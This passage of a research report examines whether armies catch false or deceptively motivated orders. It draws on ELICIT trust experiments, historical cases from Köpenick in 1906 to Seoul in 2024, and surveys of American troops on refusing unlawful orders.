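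Clues to a concealed purpose would usually reach people whose job isn't to assess them. The clerk who notices the missing umpires has no team to tell that is responsible for detecting a coup. Alberts and Vassiliou also give a real example of a clue that was passed on too slowly. After the Oslo bombing of July 2011, a member of the public gave police a description of the likely attacker and his car's registration number. This information took two hours to reach the right people, and by then the attacker had begun shooting people on the island of Utøya.

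The simulated members of a hierarchy also ignored about 20% of the facts they received, while members of an edge organization processed them all. Alberts and Vassiliou attribute this partly to people in hierarchies having narrow responsibilities and giving low priority to anything outside them. That is plausible, but simulated agents behave as their designers set them up to, so the figure is weak evidence of how many odd facts a real lieutenant would ignore.

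### Warning a team about moles

One ELICIT experiment comes closer to the problem of false orders because the researchers told some players not to trust one another. For *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, Powley and Nissen (2009) recruited 136 graduate students, who were military officers and government employees from the United States and allied countries, and divided them into eight groups of 17. Half the groups worked as hierarchies and half as edge organizations. Within each half, some groups received instructions meant to create trust and others received instructions meant to create mistrust.

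The trust groups heard that they were well qualified and that their colleagues shared information freely. The mistrust groups heard that the researchers doubted their abilities, that colleagues often withheld information, and that people in earlier sessions had enjoyed spreading false information. The researchers told the mistrust groups to "be wary of moles and free-riders", but they describe no actual moles or false clues.

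Powley and Nissen scored accuracy as the share of the four questions a player got right, and speed by how soon the player answered. They chart the average scores, but one can also estimate the gaps between them from their analysis of variance. With *n* people (here about 34) in each of the four combinations, the sum of squares for an effect is *nL*²/4, where *L* is the corresponding contrast between the four averages.

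For speed, *L* is about 0.05 for structure and 0.26 for the interaction between structure and trust. The edge organization's lead under trust and its lead under mistrust therefore add up to 0.05 and differ by 0.26. The sums of squares give only the size of each effect, so the directions come from the paper's text. The edge organization was ahead by about 0.15 under trust and behind by about 0.10 under mistrust. The slowest player took 2,872 seconds, so these gaps are about seven minutes and five minutes. The same calculation for accuracy gives the rest of the table.

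| | Time behind the fastest combination | Accuracy below the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Edge organization, trust | Fastest | Most accurate |
| Hierarchy, mistrust | About 1 minute | 0.21 |
| Edge organization, mistrust | About 6 minutes | 0.22 |
| Hierarchy, trust | About 7 minutes | 0.24 |

Trust made the edge organizations about six minutes faster and the hierarchies about six minutes slower, so its effects cancel out in the average across both structures. *Trust, mistrust, and organizational design* (Moonier, Greene and Baker, 2008), the student thesis that produced many of the results, therefore concludes that trust is "non-significant" when decisions have to be quick, which is true only of that average.

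On accuracy, however, three of the combinations scored about the same, and the edge organization with trust scored well above them. Its players answered an average of nearly one more of the four questions correctly than players in a hierarchy with trust.

This is probably because an edge organization depends on its members choosing to pass clues on, and people who suspect their colleagues may pass on fewer. In a hierarchy, the software largely determines who sees what, so suspicion has less effect. It is harder to explain why trust slowed the hierarchies down. Players who expected nothing from their colleagues may have answered early, while trusting players waited for clues that never reached their screens. Powley and Nissen expected this finding to be controversial and called for a replication.

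### Should a force without trust stick to hierarchy?

Powley and Nissen (2012) titled the published version of the research *If You Can't Trust, Stick to Hierarchy*, but they report in the abstract that hierarchies performed "well below" flexible structures.

The 2009 data support the advice on speed, since suspicious hierarchies answered about five minutes sooner than suspicious edge organizations in a game of about 45 minutes. They don't support it on accuracy, where the hierarchy led by about 0.01, or roughly one extra correct answer for every twenty players. Powley and Nissen call this difference negligible in one passage but say in another that the hierarchy is superior on both measures. In *Analysis of the relationships among trust antecedents, organizational structures, and performance outcomes*, Seykora (2009) describes the hierarchy's accuracy as more resilient to changes in trust.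 It did change less, but it wasn't high to begin with.

For detecting false orders, accuracy usually matters more than a five-minute difference in speed, although five minutes could matter in a coup. Judging by these results, an army that has lost trust would gain almost no accuracy by becoming more rigid, and it might cut the sideways links its units need to warn one another. Restoring trust would help more, provided the army allows enough sideways contact for trust to have an effect.

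Edge organizations whose members had heard about moles did much worse than trusting ones, although nobody was deceiving them. This suggests that an attacker might weaken a force that works by mission command with little effort, by letting it discover one clumsy forgery so that its officers suspect each other.

An army still has to warn its officers when false orders are circulating, but it could name the suspect radio net or headquarters so that they don't doubt the colleagues they need to consult. The experiment's warning was vague, and it came with remarks about the players' abilities that may have annoyed them as much as the warning made them wary. No group received neutral instructions, so the gap could be due to the benefit of encouragement as well as the harm of mistrust.

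### What the game leaves out

There were only eight groups, two in each combination. The statistical tests treat the players as independent, but members of a group depended on shared clues. One unusually quick group could therefore account for much of a five-minute gap.

A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment lied, so it could measure the drawbacks of suspicion but not its benefit, which is that people detect lies. The suspicious groups might have done better than the others if there had been real moles.

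ELICIT players also know from the start that there is a plot and that their clues are pieces of it. The lieutenant at the broadcasting building thinks she is on an exercise, so she first has to suspect that there is something to work out. No ELICIT result indicates how often an officer in her position would.

Finally, the game compares communication structures, which are only part of a command philosophy. Players in both structures knew the purpose of their work, which subordinates under detailed command might not. Mission command also keeps its commanders, unlike an edge organization, and an army using detailed command could still let neighbouring companies talk freely. Manso also points out that ELICIT has no vehicles, weapons or decisions with consequences. An advantage for the edge organization therefore supports sideways contact, and mission command only indirectly.

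### A direct experiment

A direct experiment would have to separate the effect of command style from the effect of contact between neighbouring teams. Teams of five officers could each run a company in a two-day exercise conducted by radio and computer, with no live ammunition. Half the teams would work under mission command and half under detailed command. Within each half, some teams could contact their neighbours freely and others only through headquarters. All the teams would need some days of practice first, since a team that has just changed its way of working may do badly for that reason alone.

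Each team would receive about thirty orders. Three would be surprising but genuine, to measure false alarms. Only one would be false, and it would come late on the second day, because a team that has exposed one false order will suspect all later ones.

Some teams would receive a forged order. For the others, the organizers would plant a false report with the commander's staff or in their software, so that the commander issued the false order in good faith. Several teams could each see something that contradicted the report, so that officers could discover the truth independently.

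Researchers can easily record queries, refusals and warnings, how long each took, and whether a query went through an independent channel. Whether officers noticed something wrong is harder to measure, because asking them if an order seemed odd would make them suspicious. They could instead rate every order throughout the exercise for how well they understood it and how well it fitted the situation. Interviews afterwards would help, though officers who had been fooled might claim to have had doubts.

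The experiment would need far more than eight groups. If 20% of teams under detailed command and 60% under mission command exposed the false order, researchers would need about 23 teams on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing just one kind of false order would therefore take 230 officers. If the rates were 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 97 teams on each side, or nearly a thousand officers.

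A cheaper pilot could adapt ELICIT. The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* page offers the software and past data free to members of its research community, who agree to run standard hierarchy and edge games and share their results. Halfway through a game, the "where" team could receive an instruction, apparently from the leader, to send all its clues to one colleague and stop work. In some games the instruction would be forged, and in others the leader would send it after the organizers gave a false reason for doing so. The pilot might show whether teams more often fail to notice a false order or notice it but don't ask about it, though a 45-minute computer game wouldn't show how officers behave in the field.

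## Historical cases

Nobody has run that experiment, but soldiers have received deceptive orders. An impostor has commanded them, conspirators have issued orders in their own general's name, and governments have hidden an operation's purpose. In each case it helps to ask who was free to depart from the order, what reason the soldiers heard, who checked it and through what channel, and what happened next.

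### Köpenick, 1906

On 16 October 1906 a shoemaker and former convict named Wilhelm Voigt took command of ten Prussian soldiers near Berlin, although he had never served in the army. He wore a captain's uniform pieced together from several second-hand shops (Hett, 2008, *The “Captain of Köpenick” and the Transformation of German Criminal Justice, 1891–1914*). He told the soldiers he was acting for the kaiser, took them by train to the town of Köpenick and occupied the town hall. Then he sent the mayor and the treasurer to Berlin under guard and left with 3,557 marks from the town's cash box.

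*Der „Hauptmann von Köpenick“ ein Hangtäter?* (Rosenau, 2010) reprints the Berlin court's judgment, which describes how Voigt chose his men. He found out when certain guard parties changed over, and picked ones that crossed remote ground with only a lance corporal in charge. He first stopped four men coming from a swimming bath. Their lance corporal took him for an officer because he behaved like one, and obediently fetched six more from a firing range. The soldiers learned at the railway station that they were going to Köpenick. Voigt mentioned that he was going to arrest the mayor only after he had given them lunch in Köpenick and had them fix bayonets.

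These soldiers had no discretion. *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism* (Schneider, 2024) cites an infantry manual that counted every officer and NCO in the army as a soldier's superior. Under the military code, a soldier who questioned a superior faced arrest, or up to three years in prison if he did it in front of others. The police had little more freedom, since a royal order of 1855 required them to accept an officer's uniform as sufficient proof of his identity.

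Several people in the town hall had doubts. The chief municipal secretary, a former soldier, wondered whether this was the work of a madman or a small exercise. The treasurer didn't want to close the accounts without the mayor's approval and went to find him, which might have been a useful check. But Voigt met him on the stairs and threatened to arrest him. The treasurer went back, counted out the money and asked for a receipt, which Voigt signed with a false name.

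The mayor, Georg Langerhans, was a lawyer and a reserve lieutenant. He asked for a warrant more than once, and Voigt replied that his soldiers were his authority. Langerhans also noticed that Voigt's uniform didn't quite follow regulations, and told his wife that the man was probably mentally ill. When asked in court why he hadn't challenged Voigt about the uniform, he said he might have if he'd had six weeks to think about it.

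After Voigt left, town councillors tried to contact the district administrator and the military commandant's headquarters in Berlin. Both offices at first took the enquiry for a practical joke and were slow to reply, so the councillors' independent channel was initially of little use.

The German army had been committed to *Auftragstaktik* for 18 years when, in 1906, ten of its soldiers followed Voigt, a stranger, onto a train. This suggests that the freedom to judge an order, and any protection it gave, stopped well above the rank of lance corporal. Voigt's choice of victims supports this. However, he never had to convince a regular officer, so nobody knows whether one would have stopped him. Langerhans held a commission, saw that something was wrong and still gave in, though he had armed soldiers at his door.

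Historians have long cited the affair as proof of German servility towards the military. Benjamin Ziemann disputes this and emphasizes how theatrical it was. Schneider sides with the older view and argues that years of rumours about a military coup had made the arrest believable. One local newspaper reported the arrest as genuine and added that the mayor must have done something serious. Most Germans laughed at the victims and assumed they would have seen through Voigt, like the nurses who were sure they would refuse Dr Smith. The criminologist Gustav Aschaffenburg was less confident and admitted that con men had fooled him many times.

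### Berlin, 20 July 1944

Operation Valkyrie was a genuine German emergency plan that told the Replacement Army, the part of the army stationed at home, how to restore order if Allied bombing or a revolt by forced labourers caused a breakdown. General Friedrich Olbricht, Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg, who wanted to overthrow Hitler, rewrote the plan so that the same troops would disarm the SS and arrest the Nazi leadership. On 20 July 1944 Stauffenberg left a bomb at the Wolf's Lair, Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and flew back to Berlin believing Hitler was dead. The plotters then sent out the Valkyrie orders, saying that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders was trying to seize power.

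The plotters' Valkyrie orders were false, however worthy their aim, and some were also forged. Only Hitler and General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army, could start Valkyrie. When Olbricht asked Fromm to do so, Fromm telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at the Wolf's Lair and learned that Hitler was alive. Fromm refused, so the plotters locked him up and issued orders in his name.

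Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, sealed off the government district on the orders of his real superior, General Paul von Hase, the city commandant and a member of the plot. The order's purpose was concealed from Remer, and Hase would have confirmed the order if Remer had queried it.

Hans Hagen, a lieutenant who had been giving the battalion a lecture that day, was the first to doubt the story. Remer let him go and ask Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and later went to see Goebbels himself. Goebbels telephoned the Wolf's Lair and handed Remer the receiver. Hitler, who had personally given Remer a medal the year before, told him to crush the revolt. Remer turned his troops against the plotters, and by early the next morning Stauffenberg and Olbricht were dead.

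Accounts differ on whether Remer went to Goebbels to question him or to arrest him. Remer is a poor witness, since he later co-founded a neo-Nazi party and played up his part in the affair. But he certainly checked his orders, and the check worked because it bypassed Hase. It also depended on Remer recognizing a voice on the telephone, which would be much weaker evidence today.

Remer's rank clearly mattered. As a battalion commander, he could send a lieutenant across the city and then leave his post to see a minister, while one of Voigt's lance corporals would have risked prison just by asking a question. Mission command may have mattered less. Hase had told Remer exactly what to seal off, so Remer didn't have to work out how to achieve the order's stated aim. He discovered the plot because a visitor was suspicious and the minister could telephone Hitler, who was supposed to be dead.

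The rest of the army received the orders by teleprinter. Coding and sending them took hours, and many reached the military districts after the senior staff had gone home. At about half past six German radio announced that Hitler had survived, and Keitel was telephoning the districts to tell them not to obey Berlin. Many commanders therefore had two sets of orders that contradicted each other, and they reacted differently:

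- General Joachim von Kortzfleisch, who commanded the Berlin district, came to the plotters' headquarters, refused to believe that Hitler was dead and demanded to see Fromm. The plotters detained him.
- In Vienna the staff carried out the orders and detained senior party and SS officials, then released them after Hitler's headquarters intervened.
- In Paris, where the military governor belonged to the conspiracy, soldiers arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander in the west, telephoned East Prussia, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to join.

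The officers in Vienna had good grounds to obey the order, which was properly formatted, gave a plausible reason and matched an existing plan. The regime survived mostly because Keitel's warning reached many headquarters before they had done anything irreversible. This fits Naunihal Singh's view that officers in a coup do what they expect other officers to do.

A false alarm five days earlier had also hurt the plotters. On 15 July Olbricht had alerted troops around Berlin because he expected Stauffenberg to attack that day. When the attack didn't happen, he passed the alert off as an exercise. The alert drew attention to him, although in theory a rehearsal makes the next order look routine. He couldn't risk another early alert, so on 20 July he lost valuable time waiting for confirmation.

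Soldiers under Major Friedrich Jakob occupied the Berlin broadcasting building for the plotters without difficulty, and he told the staff to stop transmitting. They assured him that they had, but the equipment in use was in a nearby bunker, and he didn't know enough about broadcasting to check. The station stayed on the air. Here the plotters' own ignorance of the task allowed the staff to deceive their soldiers.

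### Russian troops, February 2022

Many of the Russian soldiers sent into Ukraine on 24 February 2022 reportedly thought they were going on an exercise. Their orders were not false, because they came from the soldiers' lawful command and served its purposes. The case therefore tests whether people recognize a false reason for an order, as the lieutenant at the broadcasting building would have to.

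There is good evidence that few people knew of the invasion plan. Vladimir Putin hid it from his troops and most senior leaders until days or even hours before the attack, according to Geopolitic.ro (2023). The Insider's *RUSI*, an article about a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reports that even deputy chiefs in the General Staff learned of it only days ahead. Captured documents support this. Babel's *The New York Times showed a detailed plan* describes invasion orders for part of the 26th Tank Regiment dated 23 February, and four independent military analysts considered the documents credible.

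The documents show that orders came late, but not that anyone lied to the soldiers about an exercise. That claim rests mainly on prisoners' testimony. Business Insider's *Captured Russians said their leaders lied about the plan to invade Ukraine* (2022) cites several prisoners, including a lieutenant who said he had learned of the invasion the night before. In Fakty's *Troops In Crimea Prepared For War Back In January 2022* (2022), an officer from a unit in Crimea said that commanders had told the men to expect an exercise, but that the officers knew this was untrue. He said the unit had been getting body armour, live ammunition and grenades, along with almost daily inspections.

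Prisoners have reason to say they knew nothing, since it makes them look less guilty and may please their captors, but not all of them said it. In *Captured Russian admits*, a statement from Ukraine's security service (SSU), a captured platoon commander said that his men had gone to war, not to drills, and had three days to take Kharkiv. This account also comes from his captors. Knowledge probably varied by unit and rank, with privates knowing least.

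Some commanders may also have half believed the story. An analyst quoted by Defence and Security suggests that talk of an exercise may have reflected what much of the high command expected, something close to an administrative move. The tank regiment's orders, which planned an almost unopposed 24-hour dash, are consistent with that. If so, a lieutenant who checked the stated reason with his superiors would have been asking people who sincerely expected no real fighting.

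Most soldiers went ahead after learning the truth. By then they were in columns at the border, with their officers beside them and a few hours to decide. Some later surrendered or abandoned their vehicles. A dozen national guardsmen from Krasnodar refused to cross the border, and a court in the Caucasus later upheld the dismissal of 115 others who had refused to take part. These guardsmen knew where they were going, so their cases involve refusing an order rather than detecting a deception.

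The secrecy left Russian units unprepared for serious fighting, as The Insider reports, and they adapted badly once it began. The University of Auckland's *Lessons from Ukraine the West should learn* (2022) blames a rigid command structure in which field commanders persisted with losing tactics while they waited for Moscow's permission to withdraw. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, by Zabrodskyi et al., describes a culture of reinforcing failure until superiors change the orders, though this is less pronounced in the air force.

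Soldiers who can carry out their tasks without knowing the purpose are easy to send anywhere, but they don't know what to do when the plan fails. This weakness ruined an invasion of a large country, but it would matter much less to plotters who need to hold three buildings for one night.

RUSI's *Russia's military is easy to fool* (2022) found that deception had worked against Russian forces at every level and in all three services. This is weak evidence that detailed command makes an army gullible, because two of the report's four authors had held senior posts in Ukraine, the data came from the Ukrainian side, and nobody measured how often the Russians fooled the Ukrainians. If deception succeeded even at the top, where officers do make decisions, then discretion was not much protection either.

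### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution lets the National Assembly lift martial law by majority vote, so he sent soldiers to the building. But 190 of the Assembly's 300 members got inside and voted to lift martial law at about 1 a.m., and he complied three and a half hours later. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none. Criminal courts have since sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection and convicted several generals, including Park An-su, the martial law commander, who received ten years in 2026.

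These orders also came from the real commander-in-chief. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had meant to stop the vote and had told General Kwak Jong-geun, the head of special forces, to break in and drag people out of the chamber. Soldiers lower down knew much less, and some special forces troops reportedly thought they were being sent on an operation concerning North Korea until they landed among lawmakers and protesters.

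A routine procedure caused one of the most important delays. The helicopters carrying special forces needed permission to enter the restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the operations chief of the Capital Defense Command, withheld it three times because nobody would explain the flight's purpose. Army headquarters eventually overruled him, but the operation had been delayed by about 40 minutes, during which more lawmakers reached the Assembly. Kim's job already required him to ask why a flight was entering the airspace, so he didn't need to suspect a plot to hold it up. Strict procedure is usually a feature of detailed command, but here it provided the check on improper orders that mission command is supposed to provide.

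Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded a security group in the same organization, had more information to judge by. He testified that his superior, General Lee Jin-woo, ordered him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho replied soon afterwards that his unit could not do this alone, and asked Lee to talk to the special forces commander. He also told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon's lawyers attacked his testimony, but if it is accurate, Cho could infer from the order itself that its likely purpose was to keep members of parliament from voting.

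The Defense Counterintelligence Command sent teams to the National Election Commission to take or copy its servers. An officer in charge consulted the command's legal staff, who objected strongly, and the teams waited nearby without going in. The lawyers belonged to the same organization, but they based their opinion on the law rather than taking it from whoever had planned the operation.

Hardly any of these officers refused outright or warned the public. They asked questions, waited and passed the problem to someone else. The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Slow compliance is less brave and less visible than refusal, but it can defeat a plot that has to succeed before a vote.

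Everyone involved had a reason to seem reluctant afterwards, so their accounts may be unreliable. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, whose 707th Special Mission Group broke windows to enter the National Assembly building, told reporters a few days later that the defence minister had used his men. He later told the Constitutional Court that he had not received any order to drag lawmakers out.

Knowing the purpose seems to have mattered. The officers who stalled had either recognized the purpose of the task or failed to get an explanation. Those who recognized it did so from television, the wording of the task and the crowd outside, rather than from a statement of the commander's intent, and all three sources would have been available under detailed command too. The officers also knew what might happen to those who obeyed, because their country had put two former presidents on trial in the 1990s for an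 earlier military takeover.

### Launch crews and Major Hering's question

Nuclear missile crews work under the strictest form of detailed command. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers receive a coded message and compare it with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, they turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere has to do the same before anything launches. The crew are not told why they are launching, but the procedure makes a forged order very hard to pass off.

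In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to be a nuclear missile launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry decided that a launch officer had no need to know this. Hering insisted that he did, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

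His question was about an authentic order given for a bad purpose, which no code can detect. The Air Force had a serious reason for not wanting launch officers to ask it. An attack might leave only minutes to respond, and an enemy who thought crews would stop to debate might be less afraid of retaliation. It is also unclear what a crew would do with an explanation, since two officers underground have nothing to check it against, unlike the captain at the bridge, who can compare hers with the trucks in the town.

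Any check on whether an order serves its purpose therefore has to happen before it reaches the crew, among the people around the president. If they all believed a false warning of attack, the order would be authentic, and crews who obeyed it would be doing their job correctly.

A disputed story from the Cuban missile crisis suggests that an officer might notice a mistaken launch order even when its codes are valid. John Bordne, who served with a missile unit on Okinawa, has said that his crew received such an order in October 1962. By his account, Captain William Bassett hesitated because American forces were still one step below the alert level at which a launch should have been possible, and his query revealed that the order was a mistake. Other veterans of the unit say this never happened. If it did, the crew caught the mistake through a discrepancy in procedure, without needing to know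 the order's purpose.

### Working towards a genuine leader

Hering worried about people who carry out a harmful order without asking about its purpose. The opposite danger is that people know the purpose and go further than anyone told them to. The historian Ian Kershaw calls this "working towards the Führer" in his biography of Hitler. He took the phrase from Werner Willikens, an agriculture official who said in a 1934 speech that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended, so people should try to work towards him along the lines he would wish.

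In Kershaw's account, Hitler often set only broad aims. Officials and party leaders competed for his favour by guessing what he wanted and proposing ways to achieve it. The more radical proposals tended to win, so persecution escalated without a detailed order for each step. In the Polish territories that Germany annexed in 1939, Hitler told his regional leaders to make their regions German and said he would ask no questions about their methods. Albert Forster did this largely by declaring Poles to be German. His neighbour and rival Arthur Greiser, who took racial doctrine more seriously, deported and murdered people on a vast scale.

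This resembles mission command, but no outsider was exploiting the system. Hitler was the genuine authority and the aim was his, so an official who asked would have been told he had understood it correctly. None of the checks against false orders would have helped. Officials were unwilling to reject the aim itself, as the duty to refuse would require.

The thesis is still relevant to false orders because it shows how much subordinates will add to an aim they believe comes from their leader. If someone had changed the aim without Hitler's knowledge, Greiser would presumably have worked just as hard towards the new one.

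The comparison has limits. Armies that practise mission command want a clear intent, one responsible commander and initiative within bounds, while Nazi officials had vague aims and overlapping powers. Detailed command does not prevent atrocities either. The Commissar Order of 1941 specifically required German troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers, and many units did. Kershaw also did not mean that other people's initiative made Hitler less responsible.

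### Comparing the cases

We can't estimate from these cases how often each kind of force catches a false order, since historians know about Voigt only because the money was gone and about Valkyrie only because Hitler survived. The cases also don't show how many genuine orders officers doubted in the same years, so we can't use them to calculate a rate of false alarms.

Comparing one army with another is also risky, because they differ in much more than command style. The colonels in Seoul faced prison if they obeyed, while Voigt's soldiers faced it for asking a question. Comparing ranks within one army is somewhat better. In Berlin and Seoul, the people who queried an order or stalled were mostly officers with a unit or staff of their own, while those under them mostly went where they were sent. That fits the idea that discretion protects a force. But senior officers also had telephones,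 lawyers and contacts outside their chain of command, and Remer might have been unable to check his orders without Goebbels's telephone. In these cases, the effect of being free to question an order can't be separated from the effect of having someone independent to ask.

| Case | Who had discretion | Reason the subordinates heard | Who checked, and by what path | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
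| Köpenick, 1906 | No one among the soldiers | The kaiser's command | The mayor asked the impostor himself; councillors contacted outside offices too late | The soldiers obeyed and Voigt escaped with the money |
| Berlin, 1944 | Remer and the district commanders | Hitler was dead and party leaders were seizing power | Fromm, Kluge and Remer, through telephone calls to Hitler's headquarters | The coup failed and the regime survived |
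| Russia, 2022 | Very few below the top | An exercise, in many units | No known check that changed the outcome | Most soldiers went in unprepared; a few refused |
| Seoul, 2024 | Colonels and generals, in practice | Little or nothing; for some, North Korea | Staff officers asked about the flight's purpose or consulted lawyers; others saw the news | Delays helped the Assembly to vote in time |
| American launch crews | No one in the crew | None | The crew checks codes, but not the purpose | Hering lost his career for asking |
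| Nazi officials, in Kershaw's account | Officials and regional leaders | Hitler's real but broad aims | A query would have confirmed the aim | Subordinates made the persecution worse |

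## Surveys of soldiers

Researchers have surveyed soldiers about how their superiors lead and which orders they would refuse. These surveys include thousands of soldiers who have never received a deceptive order, while historians can study only the few who have.

### How much freedom soldiers report

The U.S. Army regularly asks its leaders about their superiors in the Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL). *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) reports the answers of 20,015 soldiers from sergeant to colonel, with a stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points or less.

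| What soldiers reported in late 2015 | Share |
|---|---|
| Their immediate superior is effective at demonstrating the principles of mission command | 71–78% |
| They can determine the best way to do their duties | 76% |
| They may learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Their superior stays approachable for input and questions | 61% |
| Their superior involves them in decisions or planning | 56% |

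The first three rows are hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Army promotes mission command but doesn't practise it. Riley and colleagues note that soldiers tend to rate their own superior more favourably than superiors in general, which may explain the discrepancy. A captain can think that her colonel gives her plenty of freedom but that the Army as a whole does not.

The other 24% in the second row were not necessarily micromanaged, because CASAL questions usually have a neutral answer.

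The 61% figure may matter most for catching false orders, because a subordinate who is free to choose her methods but hesitates to ask questions has only part of what mission command is supposed to give her. If the same people answered both questions, between 37% and 61% of them had both the freedom and an approachable superior. But the 61% comes from a question about how superiors develop their subordinates, so it may better reflect subordinates' willingness to ask for career advice than their willingness to challenge an order.

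The answers also vary by rank, with more senior soldiers generally viewing Army leadership more favorably. Majors, colonels and senior sergeants are more likely than those below them to feel that the organization's leaders trust its members. The sample starts at sergeant, so it excludes the privates who would stand at the doors of the broadcasting building.

Riley and colleagues found strong links between mission command, trust and how effective soldiers think their leaders are. This fits the idea that giving subordinates freedom builds trust, but the same person usually supplied all the ratings, and a soldier who likes his captain will tend to rate her highly on everything. The links also don't show whether freedom leads to trust or commanders give more freedom to people they already trust.

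A quarter of active-duty respondents called workload stress a serious problem, and one common source was poor guidance about what they had to do. An officer who often gets unclear instructions from her real superiors has little reason to be suspicious of unclear instructions from someone else.

These figures are eleven years old and cover only one army. They predate the 2019 rewrite of the Army's doctrine, so they can't show whether the rewrite changed anything. The Army was still running the survey in late 2022, when Moshier's *Center for Army Profession Annual Survey of Army Leadership* described a random sample drawn from the Army's personnel database.

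### Which orders soldiers say they would refuse

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Carpenter and Santoso report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment.

UMass Amherst (2025) summarized the result by saying that 80% of the troops understood their duty to uphold the law even when ordered to violate it. The 80% seems to be everyone who gave another answer. Asked to describe an unlawful order, about a quarter of the troops wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and just over 40% gave examples. The most common example, given by 26%, was harming civilians.

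Fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey particular orders, such as to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), a second-hand summary of the lab's results, the lab asked which acts were so obviously unlawful that the troops would have no choice but to disobey. The most common answer was shooting unarmed civilians (45%), followed by starving a civilian population (43%), holding people in inhumane conditions (38%) and torturing prisoners (37%).

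The drop from 80% to 45% suggests that many people who accept the duty in general are less sure when it applies. It doesn't show that the other 55% would shoot unarmed civilians. If the troops were ticking items on a list, some probably ticked only the two or three that struck them most.

The wording and order of the questions affected the answers. When researchers asked troops straight away about bombing a city, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first had to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey an order to do so by eight percentage points.

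Carpenter and Santoso don't explain in the article how they recruited the 818 troops, so the percentages may not hold for the whole force. The comparison between the two orderings of the questions is more reliable, provided the researchers assigned them at random. If about half the troops got each version, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 13 points. But they report no similar test with lawful orders, so the prompts might also have made troops more willing to refuse orders they should obey.

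The lab ran another survey that month with the polling company YouGov, of 750 veterans and serving personnel. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* gives the results. When asked how they would respond to an order to take part in a nuclear bombing of a city, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse, and 14%, or about a hundred people, chose "other". Many of these wrote that they would seek clarification, demand more information or protest up the chain of command. For some, the decision depended on whether they trusted the president's motives.

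These hundred or so people come closest to describing a query, which they had to write in because the researchers offered only "comply" and "refuse" as definite answers. Some of those who chose either answer would presumably also have asked a question first, so the 14% does not show how common querying would be.

Most respondents also wanted limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons. Of those who did, 44% wanted a second authority to approve any launch. That authority could ask Major Hering's question before an order reached the launch crew.

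### After the lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the intelligence community, released a video telling troops that they can and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The lab had finished its surveys nearly five months earlier, so the dispute can't have affected the responses.

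A week after the video, YouGov (2025) surveyed members of the public, not soldiers specifically. Its sample was 1,108 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, weighted to match the population. YouGov asked what a member of the military should have done with an order "they believed to be illegal", and repeated the question for four presidents.

| Should not have followed the order | Order from Trump | Order from Biden |
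|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 55% | 58% |
| People who voted for Harris in 2024 | 82% | 70% |
| People who voted for Trump in 2024 | 27% | 48% |

The totals are close because large differences in opposite directions offset each other. Respondents may have imagined different orders for each president, or given a president they liked the benefit of the doubt. If soldiers react the same way, an order forged in a leader's name would more easily fool a unit whose members all support that leader than a unit with mixed views.

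The German Marshall Fund's *Survey* of October 2026 found stronger support for refusal. The Fund and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans, and weighted the results to represent the whole country. Seventy-six percent thought it would be appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order that the leader "knew was unlawful".

The two polls differ in several ways, so no single difference explains the 21-point gap between 55% and 76%. One difference is that YouGov asked about a soldier who believed an order was illegal, while the German Marshall Fund asked about a senior leader who knew it was. The captain at the bridge would have less evidence than either of them, only a feeling that the order makes no sense.

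Polls about particular operations are even less useful here. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) reports on a September 2026 poll for Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group. Of the 156 serving members polled, 48% opposed using the military in the war with Iran. With so few respondents, that figure could be off by about eight points even if they were a random sample. More importantly, soldiers often carry out orders they disagree with, and armies expect them to.

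### Saying and doing

Carpenter concedes in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that whether troops would actually disobey unlawful orders is "a murkier question" than whether they recognize the duty to do so. Someone answering a questionnaire faces no pressure from a commander or comrades and risks nothing by choosing the honourable answer. Most of the nurses Hofling asked about an improper telephone order also predicted that they would refuse it.

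The error could go the other way for some soldiers. A serving soldier may not want to tell a stranger that he would disobey the president, even in an anonymous survey. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose work Carpenter and Santoso cite, also studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, others find it easier to disobey too. So a private who tells a pollster that he would obey might refuse if his sergeant refused first.

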